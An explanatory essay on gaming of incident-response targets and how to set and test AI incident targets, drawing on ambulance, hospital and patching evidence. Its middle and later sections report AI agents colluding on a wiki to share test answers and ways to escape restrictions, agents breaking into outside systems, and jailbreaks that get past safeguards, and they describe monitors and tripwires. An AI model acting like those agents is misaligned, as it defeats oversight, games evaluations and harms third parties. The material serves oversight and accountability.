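An average can mislead even when staff record incidents honestly, and they have a reason to record them favourably once jobs, bonuses or reputations depend on it. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, use "gaming" to mean meeting a target in ways that defeat its purpose, or letting performance slip where no target applies.

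### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart studied why the British government's targets for the money supply failed to control inflation. He concluded that a statistical pattern tends to break down once somebody uses it to control people, because people change their behaviour, a principle now known as Goodhart's law.

Short response times normally go with less harm because organisations usually achieve them by stopping faults quickly. A target makes it attractive to change the record instead, which is often cheaper. The lender would have to pay somebody to be on call to respond two hours faster at night, but an employee could cut two hours from the log by editing a start time. If enough staff do this, recorded times fall while customers suffer as much as before.

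A target can also distort work even when every record is accurate. Suppose the lender promises to contain serious incidents within two hours. Once a case has missed that limit, it counts as a miss whether containment takes three hours or three days, so staff may set it aside for one that can still meet the limit. Managers may also base next year's target on this year's result, which gives a fast team a reason to slow down. Bevan and Hood describe Soviet factory directors who held back for the same reason, learning to exceed the plan by 5% but never by 25%.

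### How to improve the number without improving safety

The lender could use any of these moves.

| Move | What the lender does | Effect on the metric |
|---|---|---|
| Start the clock late | Logs a fault from when a manager confirms it, three hours after a clerk spotted it | A four-hour containment becomes one hour |
| Lower the severity | Regrades a serious fault as minor after missing the limit | The case drops out of the target |
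| Close and reopen | Closes a case after a day and opens a new one when the fault returns a month later | One repair of over a month becomes two of a day each |
| Call it research | Files odd chatbot behaviour as a finding to study | No incident exists, so no clock starts |
| Set no end date | Keeps a failing model "under review" | The model never counts as overdue |
| Rename the system | Marks a scoring model as retired and runs it under a new name | The on-time retirement rate rises |
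| Count questionnaires | Treats a supplier's yearly form as monitoring | Coverage rises, but nobody checks the AI |

Each of these entries can also be honest. A fault may look serious at first and turn out to be trivial, and a careful team that starts with high grades will mostly regrade downwards. The timing of downgrades is more revealing. If most come just after a case misses its limit, and few come before, the limit is probably influencing the grades.

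### Ambulances and the eight-minute target

Some of the best evidence on gaming comes from English ambulance services. The government wanted them to reach 75% of "category A" calls, which may be immediately life-threatening, within eight minutes. From 2002 it also published a rating of zero to three stars for each ambulance trust, a local public body, and the rating depended heavily on this target. Chief executives of trusts with no stars risked losing their jobs. Bevan and Hamblin (2009), in *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*, report that three of 32 trusts met the target in 2000–01 and 26 of 31 in 2004–05.

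Inspectors from the Commission for Health Improvement then plotted how many responses took each length of time. In an accurate record, the number declines unevenly as times get longer, with no jump at eight minutes. Some trusts had a spike at eight minutes and suspiciously few responses just after it. To test this, the inspectors used the number of calls answered between 7:01 and 8:00 to predict the number in the next minute, and compared the prediction with the record. They found that staff had "corrected" times in about a third of trusts.

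The definitions also gave staff leeway. Some trusts put fewer than 10% of emergency calls in category A and others more than 50%. Many staff alleged that colleagues changed a call's category to suit the response time, but the inspectors found hard evidence of this only once. In 2006, after whistle-blowers at one trust contacted the health service's fraud investigators, an audit found that six of 31 trusts had recorded times inaccurately. Some had started the clock late, and some had changed a call's urgency afterwards to fit the response time. Staff could easily do either in an AI incident log.

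Even an accurate response time can be misleading. Public Finance's *Flawed targets and the ambulance service* explains that a paramedic on a motorbike could stop the clock, although a motorbike can't carry anyone to hospital. One in four patients who needed hospital treatment therefore had a further wait that the target did not count. The lender would do something similar if it stopped the clock after disabling the chatbot's rate calculator while automatic emails still gave customers the wrong rate.

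Yet much of the improvement was real. The inspectors estimated that the largest corrections had raised a trust's performance by at most 6%, while performance had improved by up to 20% since 1999. Wales, which had the same target but no star ratings, kept missing it, and its government lowered the target to 65% and then 60%. The English gains were narrow, however. No target required trusts to reach less urgent calls within eight minutes, and in each year only one trust reached 75% of them in that time.

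### Hospital waiting times

The case for targets is stronger still in English hospitals. By March 2003, according to the records, almost nobody in England was waiting more than 12 months for a planned admission. The figure was 10% of waiting patients in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland, none of which used star ratings. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in England's emergency departments also fell, from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% by the spring of 2004, even though more people were coming. England had also increased funding, but Bevan and Hamblin cite research which found that funding levels did not explain the differences between the UK's countries.

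Patients reported longer waits than the hospitals recorded. In 2004–05, official figures showed 96% of emergency patients leaving within four hours, but only 77% of those surveyed said they had. In 2002, auditors made spot checks at 41 trusts and found errors in at least one waiting-time measure at 19 of them, and deliberate misreporting at three.

One hospital met its waiting-time target for new eye appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. As a result, at least 25 patients lost their sight over two years, the worst known harm from the target.

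Real improvement and gaming often happened under the same target, depending mostly on the opportunity for each. Managers could shorten waits by changing shifts, hiring staff and buying vehicles, and the ratings gave them a strong reason to do so. Staff could game the figures where they entered the times themselves, definitions were loose and nobody regularly checked the data. Bevan and Hood call this lack of checking an "audit hole" and say it makes it impossible to know exactly how much of the improvement was real.

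### Workplace injury rates

People are more tempted to hide a problem when hard work barely changes the metric. American companies commonly measure safety by their recordable injury rate, the number of injuries per 200,000 hours worked (about a year's work for 100 people). *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance* (Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues, 2021) analysed 3.26 trillion hours of work and found that 96% to 98% of the variation in this rate was random, and that the rate had no discernible link to deaths.

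A company with 100 workers and two injuries a year can halve its reported injury rate by hiding one, while a real improvement in safety might take many years to show up. *Under-Reporting of Work-Related Disorders in the Workplace* (Pransky, Snyder and colleagues, 1999) surveyed workers at industrial sites where managers wanted to reach zero reported injuries. More than 85% had symptoms related to their work, but fewer than 5% had officially reported an injury or illness in the past year. Some feared reprisals, and others thought pain was a normal part of the job.

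How much bonuses add to this is less certain. Several experts told the Government Accountability Office for a 2012 review that rewards for low injury rates discourage reporting, but the office found little research on whether they do.

A company may have only a few serious AI incidents a year, and the people who know about them may be the ones who would be blamed. A target for fewer incidents is therefore riskier than a target for faster responses, because the easiest way to lower the count is to report fewer incidents.

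### The wiki incident

In late August 2026, independent researchers searching the internet for signs of unauthorised AI agents found that agents had taken over DseWiki, a dormant German wiki for programmers. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports roughly 17,000 posts on a site that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI's agents used it as a message board while working on timed web research tasks. They exchanged answers, tried to predict the next questions and shared ways to escape the restrictions on them.

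The wiki's edit history gives a rough timeline. The agents began posting on 24 May, and Willison notes that a human moderator was deleting their posts by 2 June. From 16 June they made about 13,000 edits in a week. Someone using OpenAI's network in San Francisco first visited the site on 21 June, and the posts stopped the next day, apart from a brief return on 1 and 2 July. The agents were therefore active for 29 days, or 39 counting the return.

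The public learned of the incident on 4 September, when the researchers published their report. In *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, Seetharaman and Satter cite two people who said that OpenAI officials had known for weeks. If the visitor of 21 June was an employee who understood what the agents were doing, the company had known for 75 days when the report was published.

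OpenAI confirmed the incident the next day. It said it had historically treated misalignment as a research question and reported it in publications such as the documents that accompany new models. It saw the wiki activity as another example of behaviour it had already described in research on its coding agents and in its safety notes for GPT-5.6, but it had handled the Hugging Face breach as a security incident.

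This explanation is plausible, since no one appears to have been injured or robbed. Research papers are also a sensible place to describe general patterns in model behaviour. But a paper about a type of behaviour doesn't warn the owner of a particular website, and a security team needs to know if agents are sharing escape methods. Other OpenAI agents broke out and reached Hugging Face within weeks.

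The research label would keep the event out of any response-time figures, though no public evidence shows that OpenAI chose it to improve a metric. Four people told Seetharaman and Satter that efforts to widen the investigation met resistance, including from legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation.

Nolan (2026) writes in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that the European Commission confirmed receiving a report from OpenAI about the wiki but would not say when. Outsiders therefore can't tell how long OpenAI took to submit the report.

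Less than two weeks after confirming the incident, OpenAI published its voluntary framework for disclosing misalignment. The main weakness is that OpenAI alone decides which cases qualify, even on appeal. It could disclose every qualifying case on time without outsiders knowing how many other cases it had rejected. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, had already told Nolan that voluntary disclosure "has its limits" and that the law should cover such events. OpenAI says its framework favours transparency even when an incident's significance is uncertain, and Fried and Sabin report that it wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers and regulators. Until it has those criteria, publishing the number of rejected cases, with a one-line reason for each, would let outsiders judge how it uses its discretion.

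### When a speed target causes harm

Staff can also do damage by following a speed target honestly, because a rule that is cautious for one system may be reckless for another. Suppose the lender must switch off any AI system within 30 minutes of an alert. Its fraud detector checks 150,000 transactions a month, or about 208 an hour, so a false alarm that takes it offline for three hours would let through more than 600 unchecked transactions. A false alarm about the chatbot would only make customers wait for a person.

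Frequent false alarms also lead people to dismiss real ones. OpenAI's rule of pausing flagged activity by default is good, but a team tired of interruptions could start calling flags false too readily. OpenAI would need to review a sample of the dismissed flags to check whether this was happening.

A fast shutdown can erase an agent's memory and temporary files, which investigators need to learn what it did and why. After the Hugging Face breach, 15 American states demanded that OpenAI preserve evidence, according to The Next Web. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, compared the outside review of that breach to investigating a plane crash after somebody had destroyed the wreckage. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard* reports that an automatic kill switch is being developed. Such a switch should save the logs as it stops the agent, because nobody will be there to do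 it by hand. But stopping the agent matters more if saving the logs would delay the shutdown long enough for more people to get hurt.

Response targets can also encourage hurried repairs. To close a case quickly, the lender's supplier might restore an old version of the chatbot that has a different fault, or block one wrong answer without fixing its cause. Retirement deadlines have a similar effect. An engineer might shut down a scoring model on 30 June to meet the target, knowing that a branch still depends on it. This would achieve full compliance but leave that branch's applicants without a decision.

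### Countermeasures and their weaknesses

An organisation can assign severity grading to someone outside the team whose performance depends on it. The grader would work from a written description of each incident, without knowing whether the team met its deadline. However, the team usually writes the description, and an independent grader can't fix a vague definition of severity.

Outside investigators have a similar problem when the company decides what they may see. OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to examine the Hugging Face breach. It limited the review to roughly the week of the breach and gave the researchers a few days in its offices. The review also left out a separate compromise of OpenAI's own systems, which continued after that week.

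Auditors can reread closed cases. If a company closed 400 incidents last year and graded 20 of them too low, an auditor who rereads 30 at random has about an 80% chance of finding at least one of the 20. But an audit of closed incidents would not have found the wiki activity, because OpenAI had treated it as research. Auditors also need to sample dismissed alerts, research findings and systems that have no end date.

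The inspectors' test for a spike at the limit is easy to run, but it works only with a lot of data. Ambulance trusts have enough because they answer thousands of calls. A lender with a dozen AI incidents a year could move three of them under the limit without leaving a visible pattern, though an auditor could check every incident individually.

Audits also need to have consequences. The inspectors identified the Wiltshire ambulance trust as one of the worst offenders for altering times. Up to three years later, after at least two changes of leadership, its control room staff were still altering them. Between April 2005 and July 2006 they changed the times of nearly 600 category A calls.

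Bevan and Hood suggest making checks unpredictable, just as drivers may know where a speed camera is but not whether it is on. For AI, an auditor could send test requests to a random selection of supposedly retired models. This makes cheating riskier, but the auditor still has to know that a model exists and what it is now called.

Pairing metrics makes some kinds of gaming pointless. Starting the clock late shortens the time to contain an incident but leaves exposure time unchanged, as long as somebody dates the onset honestly. Closing cases early raises the share that staff reopen. Leaving systems without end dates improves the on-time retirement rate but lowers the share of systems with an end date. The Blavatnik School of Government's *Performance, not theatre* recommends combining numbers with qualitative evidence, because no single metric can capture everything a public service is for.

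Pairing two metrics can fail because people concentrate on whichever one carries the penalty. Star ratings drew on about 50 targets and indicators, but ambulance trusts improved most on the target that most threatened their rating and barely improved on one that mattered less to it. Both metrics therefore need to affect the same people's pay or reputation.

Bevan and Hamblin would also measure outcomes, such as how often a patient's heart restarts after a cardiac arrest. If ambulances seem to arrive sooner but that rate doesn't rise, somebody should ask how the times improved. The lender could compare its response times with the refunds it pays customers. Refunds also depend on how many customers a fault reaches, so a mismatch would be a reason to investigate but wouldn't prove cheating.

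Protecting people who speak up may matter most, because they can reveal things that no record shows. Whistle-blowers prompted the ambulance audit of 2006, and people familiar with the wiki incident told reporters that OpenAI had known about it. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) invites reports about AI safety and retaliation, and asks staff to raise concerns early. A company's own policy is least convincing when the complaint is about its leaders, so employees also need a safe way to go to a regulator. Protection helps only if somebody knows that the record is wrong, and the clerk who first noticed the lender's wrong interest rate may never see what time a manager entered in the log.

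## How should a target be chosen and tested?

A target can be set at the wrong level even if nobody games it. If the lender always meets a target of containing chatbot faults within 24 hours, its customers may still see a wrong interest rate for a whole day.

An organisation can copy a target from elsewhere, aim to improve on its own past performance, or work back from the amount of harm it will accept. Copying is quickest, but published lists of governance indicators often give a figure without explaining how it was derived. *Metrics & KPIs*, an entry in a vendor's glossary, describes a technology company whose scorecard includes "average incident response time under 24 hours". It doesn't explain why the company chose 24 hours or when timing starts and stops.

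A copied target lets customers compare the companies that use it, and a company that matches its peers is easier to defend after something goes wrong. Rosanes (2026), in *US cuts cyber patch window to three days as AI threats rise*, describes a new American deadline for fixing software flaws and suggests that insurers may use it as their benchmark, although it binds federal agencies and not insurers. But a deadline that suits a government network may be far too slow for a chatbot, or needlessly fast for a tool that suggests email subject lines.

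A target based on improving past performance at least starts from the organisation's own systems. The lender's customers saw the wrong rate for 29 hours and 50 minutes, so a 10% improvement would allow almost 27 hours next time. That may be a sensible first step for a team that doesn't yet know what it can achieve, but 27 hours is no more justified than 30. With only a few incidents a year, the lender also couldn't tell a 10% improvement from luck.

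### Working back from harm

Suppose a chatbot fault would mislead 30 customers an hour, and the lender decides that no single fault should mislead more than 60.

longest acceptable exposure = harm limit ÷ harm per hour = 60 ÷ 30 = 2 hours

Detection and containment must both fit into those two hours. If detection takes 90 minutes, staff have 30 minutes left to contain the fault, but they would have 90 if better monitoring cut detection to 30 minutes. The lender can then compare the cost of better monitoring with that of keeping someone on call who can act within half an hour.

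The 90 minutes should be the time within which the lender detects 90% or 95% of its faults, which is safer than using an average. With an average, the lender might notice most faults within 90 minutes but one in ten only after three hours, and that tenth would exceed the limit even if staff switched the chatbot off immediately.

The target also depends on the number of faults. Twelve faults a year that each reach 60 customers would mislead 720 people. If the board would accept only 240 a year, each fault could reach at most 20 customers, and the longest acceptable exposure would fall to 40 minutes.

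Harm can also speed up, for example when customers share a wrong answer or one faulty agent passes bad data to others. The table uses the same limit of 60 people and the same starting rate of 30 an hour.

| How the hourly rate changes | Time until the fault has harmed 60 people | People harmed after 90 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 120 minutes | 45 |
| Doubles every hour | 75 minutes | 79 |
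| Doubles every 15 minutes | 41 minutes | About 680 |

If the rate doubles every hour or faster, a lender that needs 90 minutes to detect the fault will exceed its limit before containment begins. It has to detect faults sooner, install an automatic cut-off or slow the harm. Slowing the harm may be the cheapest option. If the supplier released each chatbot update to a tenth of customers first, a steady fault would mislead three people an hour instead of 30, and the lender would have 20 hours to respond.

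A limit of 60 customers is tolerable partly because the lender can refund those who paid too much, but it can't take back someone's bank details once the chatbot has shown them to a stranger. The limit for that kind of harm might be one person, which at 30 people an hour leaves two minutes to respond. No on-call team is that fast, so the lender would need to block such disclosures automatically or keep the bank details away from the chatbot.

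Gruetzemacher reaches a similar conclusion about much larger disasters. If people could never regain control of an AI system, a plan for responding afterwards would be useless. Gruetzemacher's framework therefore calls for preparation that keeps recovery possible, such as physical controls that only people can operate to shut down energy infrastructure.

### Deadlines that tighten with the danger

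US federal agencies already face risk-based deadlines for fixing software flaws. Directive 26-04, which the cyber defence agency CISA issued on 10 June 2026, bases the deadline on four factors: whether outsiders can reach the system, whether attackers already exploit the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and how much control a successful attack gives them (CISA, 2026).

*美國CISA改漏洞管理規則，最高風險漏洞3天內須修補* (陳, 2026), an article for the Taiwanese news site iThome, lists the resulting deadlines as three days, 14 days, 60 days or the next system upgrade. The three-day limit applies, for example, to a flaw that attackers already exploit in a publicly reachable system, if they can automate the attack or use it to take full control. Before the directive, agencies usually had 14 to 21 days to fix flaws that attackers were exploiting.

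*US shortens cyber fix window to three days as AI threats rise* (Satter, 2026) reports that agencies may disable a vulnerable system or remove it from the internet instead of finishing a repair within three days. The strictest deadline therefore limits the time to containment, and an agency can meet it even if no repair exists yet.

CISA shortened the deadline partly because AI may help attackers turn a newly published fix into a working attack faster. This reason is based on the speed of harm, but CISA's announcement doesn't show a calculation that leads to three days. The agency has already used short deadlines. DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws*, reported on a Tuesday in October that agencies had until that Thursday to address flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use.

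The directive also gives agencies more time to fix minor flaws. Smith (2026) explains in *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk* that it replaces the practice of treating all flaws equally. Staff can leave a low-risk flaw until the next upgrade and spend the time on one that attackers are using. A lender could set similar limits for its AI systems, allowing minutes to deal with a chatbot that exposes bank details and a week for one that gives the wrong branch opening hours.

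The hardest part of deriving a target is choosing the harm limit. Few managers would want to sign a document accepting that 60 customers may be misled, which may be one reason organisations prefer to copy a number. But at the same rate, up to 720 customers could be misled under a 24-hour target, and nobody has had to approve that figure. The rate is an estimate, so the lender should recalculate the target after each real incident.

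### When to pause on an uncertain alert

A containment target doesn't determine whether to switch a system off when the alert may be false. Suppose an alert has a 5% chance of being real and takes an hour to check. A real fault would cause a loss of £1,000 during that hour, while pausing the system would cost £20 whether or not the alert is real.

expected loss from waiting = 5% × 1,000 = 50

cost of pausing = 20

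Pausing is the better choice because 50 is more than 20. In general, an organisation should pause when the chance that the alert is real exceeds the cost of pausing divided by the loss from delay. Here that threshold is 20 ÷ 1,000, or 2%.

If the organisation pauses on 20 such alerts, it spends 400 and on average avoids one loss of 1,000. But 19 of the 20 pauses will turn out to be unnecessary. Staff who judge each pause by its result will soon think the rule is too cautious, so managers should explain in advance that most pauses will prove unnecessary, and keep a running total of costs and avoided losses.

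A quick check can make it better to investigate before pausing. If the loss builds up evenly over the hour, a ten-minute check allows an expected loss of about 8, plus 1 for the 5% chance of having to pause afterwards. That total of 9 is less than the 20 lost by pausing immediately. The two expected losses are equal when the check takes about 23 minutes. If a conclusive check would take longer, staff should pause first and investigate afterwards.

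Some systems cost more to pause than others. If taking the lender's fraud detector offline cost 600, the same alert would justify a pause only once staff were 60% sure it was real. Meanwhile, they could take a cheaper step, such as sending the largest transactions to a person for review.

OpenAI's rule is to pause unless staff can rule out a real problem within half an hour, which is a very low threshold for pausing. This seems right for a test run, which has no customers, because a pause wastes some time and computing while an escape can damage another company.

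The organisation can estimate the 5% from past alerts. If ten of the last 200 alerts of the same kind were real, 5% is reasonable, and it doesn't need to be exact because the decision changes only below 2%. The loss is usually harder to estimate. For a possible catastrophe with a loss of 1,000,000, the threshold would be 0.002%, so following the formula would mean pausing on almost any alert. The formula then gives little help in choosing between alerts, and the organisation would do better to make pauses less disruptive and alerts more accurate.

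### Response time as part of a safety argument

A developer can also use its response time to argue that a model is safe enough to release. It can do this in a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system's risk stays below a stated limit. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument for an imaginary AI assistant that could help an amateur cause large-scale harm if its safeguards failed.

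The imaginary developer pays a red team to get past the safeguards and measures how long this takes. It then uses a mathematical model to estimate yearly harm from those times. When safeguards take more effort to evade, fewer people persist long enough to succeed. The red team keeps testing after release because the public may find tricks that it missed. If the estimate is on course to exceed the limit, the developer has one month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access.

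To test whether a month is soon enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated a sudden failure of the safeguards, in which a "universal jailbreak" lets users get an answer to any request. With their example settings, the risk takes three months to pass the limit because an amateur needs a long time to complete an attempt. A developer that responds within a month would therefore act in time.

The three months begin when the jailbreak appears, but the one month begins when the developer identifies the growing risk, which leaves about two months for detection. If the red team overlooked the jailbreak for ten weeks and the developer then took the full month it had promised, the correction would come too late.

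Neither figure is a recommendation. Clymer and colleagues call the month arbitrary, and the three months depend on uncertain estimates. Their simulation also assumes that a published jailbreak doesn't change how many people attempt to cause harm. Publicity might attract more people, which would shorten the three months. A month would be too long if a jailbreak let somebody cause large-scale harm within days, and Clymer and colleagues leave threats that fast as an open problem.

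The method is more useful than the numbers because it gives a reason for the response time. A reviewer can see that the argument would fail if the developer needed four months. It is therefore important to know whether the developer can meet its target, and Clymer and colleagues advise developers to practise their response before release.

### Drills

The simplest kind of practice is a tabletop exercise, in which people talk through an imagined emergency. CISA held its first AI tabletop exercise in 2024. According to SecurityWeek's *CISA Conducts First AI Cyber Incident Response Exercise*, more than 50 experts from government and industry spent four hours on a simulated attack involving an AI-enabled system. They looked for better ways to share information and assessed their own procedures. CISA planned to write a playbook from the lessons and test it in a second exercise.

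SecurityWeek's account includes no response times or scores. A discussion can usefully reveal that nobody knows who is allowed to switch a model off, but it can't show how long the switch-off takes.

Plans for AI emergencies are easier to find than measured results. Gruetzemacher lists several plans for a loss of control, including two from RAND, an American research institute. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a joint project of RAND, the security company Irregular and others, uses the opinions of more than 20 experts and leaders to rank what the field should do next. Incident response frameworks and playbooks came third for cost-effectiveness but did not reach the top ten for importance. A drill is still needed to show whether people can follow a playbook in time.

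The lender needs a live drill to test a time target. A manager sends a realistic alert without warning and measures how long staff take to disable a copy of the chatbot. Staff who knew the date would be waiting for the alert. Some drills should take place at night and at weekends, because a fault can begin at any hour and a 40-hour working week covers only 24% of the week.

A few successful drills are weak evidence that staff will reliably meet the target. If they meet it in all ten drills, their true failure rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. They would have to pass 59 in a row to show that the rate is below 5%. Few organisations will run that many, but ten are usually enough to expose a serious weakness. If staff fail 30% of the time, there is a 97% chance that they will fail at least one of ten drills.

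### Planted incidents

A drill that starts with an alert tests containment but not detection. To test detection, the lender can plant a harmless fault and wait for somebody to notice. For instance, a tester could set up a separate copy of the chatbot to quote the wrong rate to invented customers, then feed those conversations into the normal monitoring.

The tester knows exactly when a planted fault began, which is rarely true of real AI faults, so they can measure the time to detect it precisely. If the lender plants 20 faults and staff notice 14 within 90 minutes, it meets its detection target 70% of the time. The other six show which kinds of fault the monitoring misses or catches too late.

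OpenAI is adding similar measures to its research systems after the Hugging Face intrusion. Its plan includes automated probes that regularly test whether controls are working, and tripwires that use deception to reveal an intruder. For example, a planted fake password would expose any agent that used it.

Planted faults have two drawbacks. Testers tend to plant the kinds of fault they already know about, so a good score may be weak evidence of how well the team would handle an unfamiliar one. Staff may also mistake a planted fault for a real one and shut down a working system or report the fault to a regulator. One senior person outside the response team should know about each test and be able to stop it.

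### Replaying old records

An organisation can test a new monitor on the records of an old incident to see when it would have raised an alert. OpenAI has stated, for example, that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach at Hugging Face. This is encouraging, since a day would have been enough to stop the test runs.

But OpenAI already knew what had happened when it expanded the monitoring. An incident is easier to catch when the designers already know what to look for, and the next one may look different. A single incident also can't show how often the monitor would miss others.

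The statement gives no figure for false alarms, which matters because a monitor that paged somebody every ten minutes would also have paged them before the breach. A fairer replay would count alerts during several ordinary weeks as well as during the incident. It would also use incidents that the monitor's designers had never seen.

Most importantly, a replay tests only the software, not the staff. To learn whether staff would still let a run continue, as they did after the alert of 27 June, OpenAI would have to send them a similar alert in an unannounced drill.

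OpenAI also tested some of the safeguards it uses in its products. In one preliminary experiment, a second model reviewed the agents' actions from the incident and would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in each run it examined. In another, OpenAI gave agents new tests and counted how often they attacked systems outside their task. With the instructions and software from OpenAI's coding product, the rate could fall to less than 1% of the rate with a more basic setup.

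The second experiment is a rerun, which lets the agents adapt if a safeguard blocks their first route. A replay treats their actions as fixed, so it can't show whether they would have tried another. A rerun costs more, and it needs a secure environment because the agents are again trying to break into systems.

### Trial shutdowns and scans

The lender can test a retirement before the retirement date. In May it could shut off the old scoring model for an hour on a quiet morning, with engineers ready to switch it back on. The forgotten branch application would fail then, leaving weeks to move it off the old model. Engineers could also time the shutdown to get a realistic estimate of how long it would take in an emergency.

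A one-hour trial can miss a program that uses the model only at the end of each month, so the lender should repeat the trial at different times and for longer. It should not try this with a system whose absence could hurt someone, unless a tested replacement is already running.

After the retirement date, a regular scan can check whether the model still responds to requests. CISA's directive provides for similar outside checks on federal systems. Agencies must label every system that can be reached from the public internet, keep those systems open to CISA's scans, and confirm their list of internet addresses every quarter. If the lender had sent a weekly test request to each retired model's address, it would have found the one still running in early July instead of September.

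A scan of known addresses can't find a model that has moved to a new address. The lender can look for such models in its computing bills, because a running model costs money even if nobody has listed it.

### Do faster responses go with less harm?

Drills and scans can show that an organisation meets its target, but not that meeting it reduces harm. The nearest evidence comes from deadlines for repairing software flaws. These deadlines reduce harm only if they speed up repairs and quicker repairs lead to fewer breaches. The evidence that deadlines speed up repairs is stronger than the evidence that quicker repairs reduce breaches.

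In November 2021 CISA began a public catalogue of flaws that attackers were exploiting. Directive 22-01, the predecessor of the 2026 directive, required federal agencies to fix newer flaws within two weeks and older ones within six months. SecurityWeek reported that agencies faced no penalty for missing these deadlines.

Federal agencies seem to have sped up anyway. *KEV Catalog Reaches 1000*, written for CISA by Goldstein, Cardona and Beardsley, reports that the share of listed flaws that stayed exposed for 45 days or more fell by 72% at federal agencies. It fell by 31% among state and local governments and infrastructure operators that used CISA's scanning service but did not have to follow the directive. The difference suggests that the deadline helped, though the two groups also differ in money, staff and starting point. The Record reports that federal agencies' exposure to attack through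 listed flaws in internet-facing systems shrank by 79% between the 2022 and 2023 fiscal years.

Bitsight (2024), a company that rates organisations' security, examined 1.4 million organisations and estimated that they fixed 40% of listed flaws by CISA's deadline. For critical flaws with a one-week deadline, federal agencies, which were bound by the deadline, fixed only 53.6% on time, compared with 34.2% for other organisations.

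Half of the listed flaws were gone within 174 days, compared with 621 days for unlisted ones. That gap exaggerates the catalogue's effect, because nearly 60% of the listed flaws were critical, against 30% of the others, and organisations fix critical flaws sooner whether or not they are listed. Among flaws of medium severity, being on the list made almost no difference. Bitsight could also detect only flaws visible from the internet.

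All these figures measure repairs rather than breaches. The security company ThreatDown noted that figures on the catalogue's effect on infections or ransomware were hard to find. Evidence on breaches comes mostly from insurance claims.

Marsh McLennan's *Quantifying relationships between cybersecurity performance and likelihood of cybersecurity incidents* compared Bitsight's ratings of 12,000 organisations with the claims and incidents they reported from 2018 to 2021. About 2.35% had an incident in a given year. Of the 13 specific measures linked to incidents, the strongest correlation was for the one that covers how many systems had important flaws and how quickly the organisation fixed them. The ratings dated from the start of each year, so that year's incidents can't have caused them.

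A separate Marsh McLennan analysis used companies' answers to questionnaires. Companies that fixed serious flaws within seven days were half as likely to have an incident, but only 24% did so, according to StrategicRISK's *New analysis reveals which cybersecurity controls are most effective*.

Neither result proves that speed prevented the incidents, because a company that fixes flaws within a week probably also trains its staff, limits access and keeps good backups. Companies may overstate their speed in questionnaires, and both studies miss breaches that nobody reported to an insurer.

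Marsh McLennan's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* reports that organisations that regularly ran response drills were 13% less likely to have a material cyber event. Drills rehearse the response to a breach, so it's hard to see how they could directly prevent one. Marsh McLennan suggests that planning encourages safer behaviour and stronger controls. It is also possible that careful organisations tend both to run drills and to have stronger controls.

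A replay of past attacks can avoid this problem because it changes only the speed of the updates. *Software Updates Strategies* (2022) tested different update schedules against real hacking campaigns from 2008 to 2020. About one in four campaigns could succeed even against an organisation that updated immediately. With a more realistic delay of up to a month, the odds of a successful attack were five times as high.

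Woods and Seymour (2023), in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?*, reviewed studies of many security measures. They found that managing the "attack surface", the set of systems an attacker could reach, ranked first for effectiveness, and the speed of repairs consistently ranked second. Managing the attack surface includes switching off forgotten systems, so the finding indirectly supports measuring retirements as well as response times.

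None of these studies covers AI incidents, and their results may not carry over. A software flaw does no harm until somebody attacks it, so a slow repair is often harmless. The lender's chatbot misleads customers from the moment the fault begins, so a fast response to that fault is more certain to help. But software repairs usually start from a known flaw with a fix available, while an AI developer may first have to work out what went wrong.

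A similar study of AI would need to record how many people each incident harmed as well as how long it lasted. It would also have to compare systems with similar uses and numbers of users.
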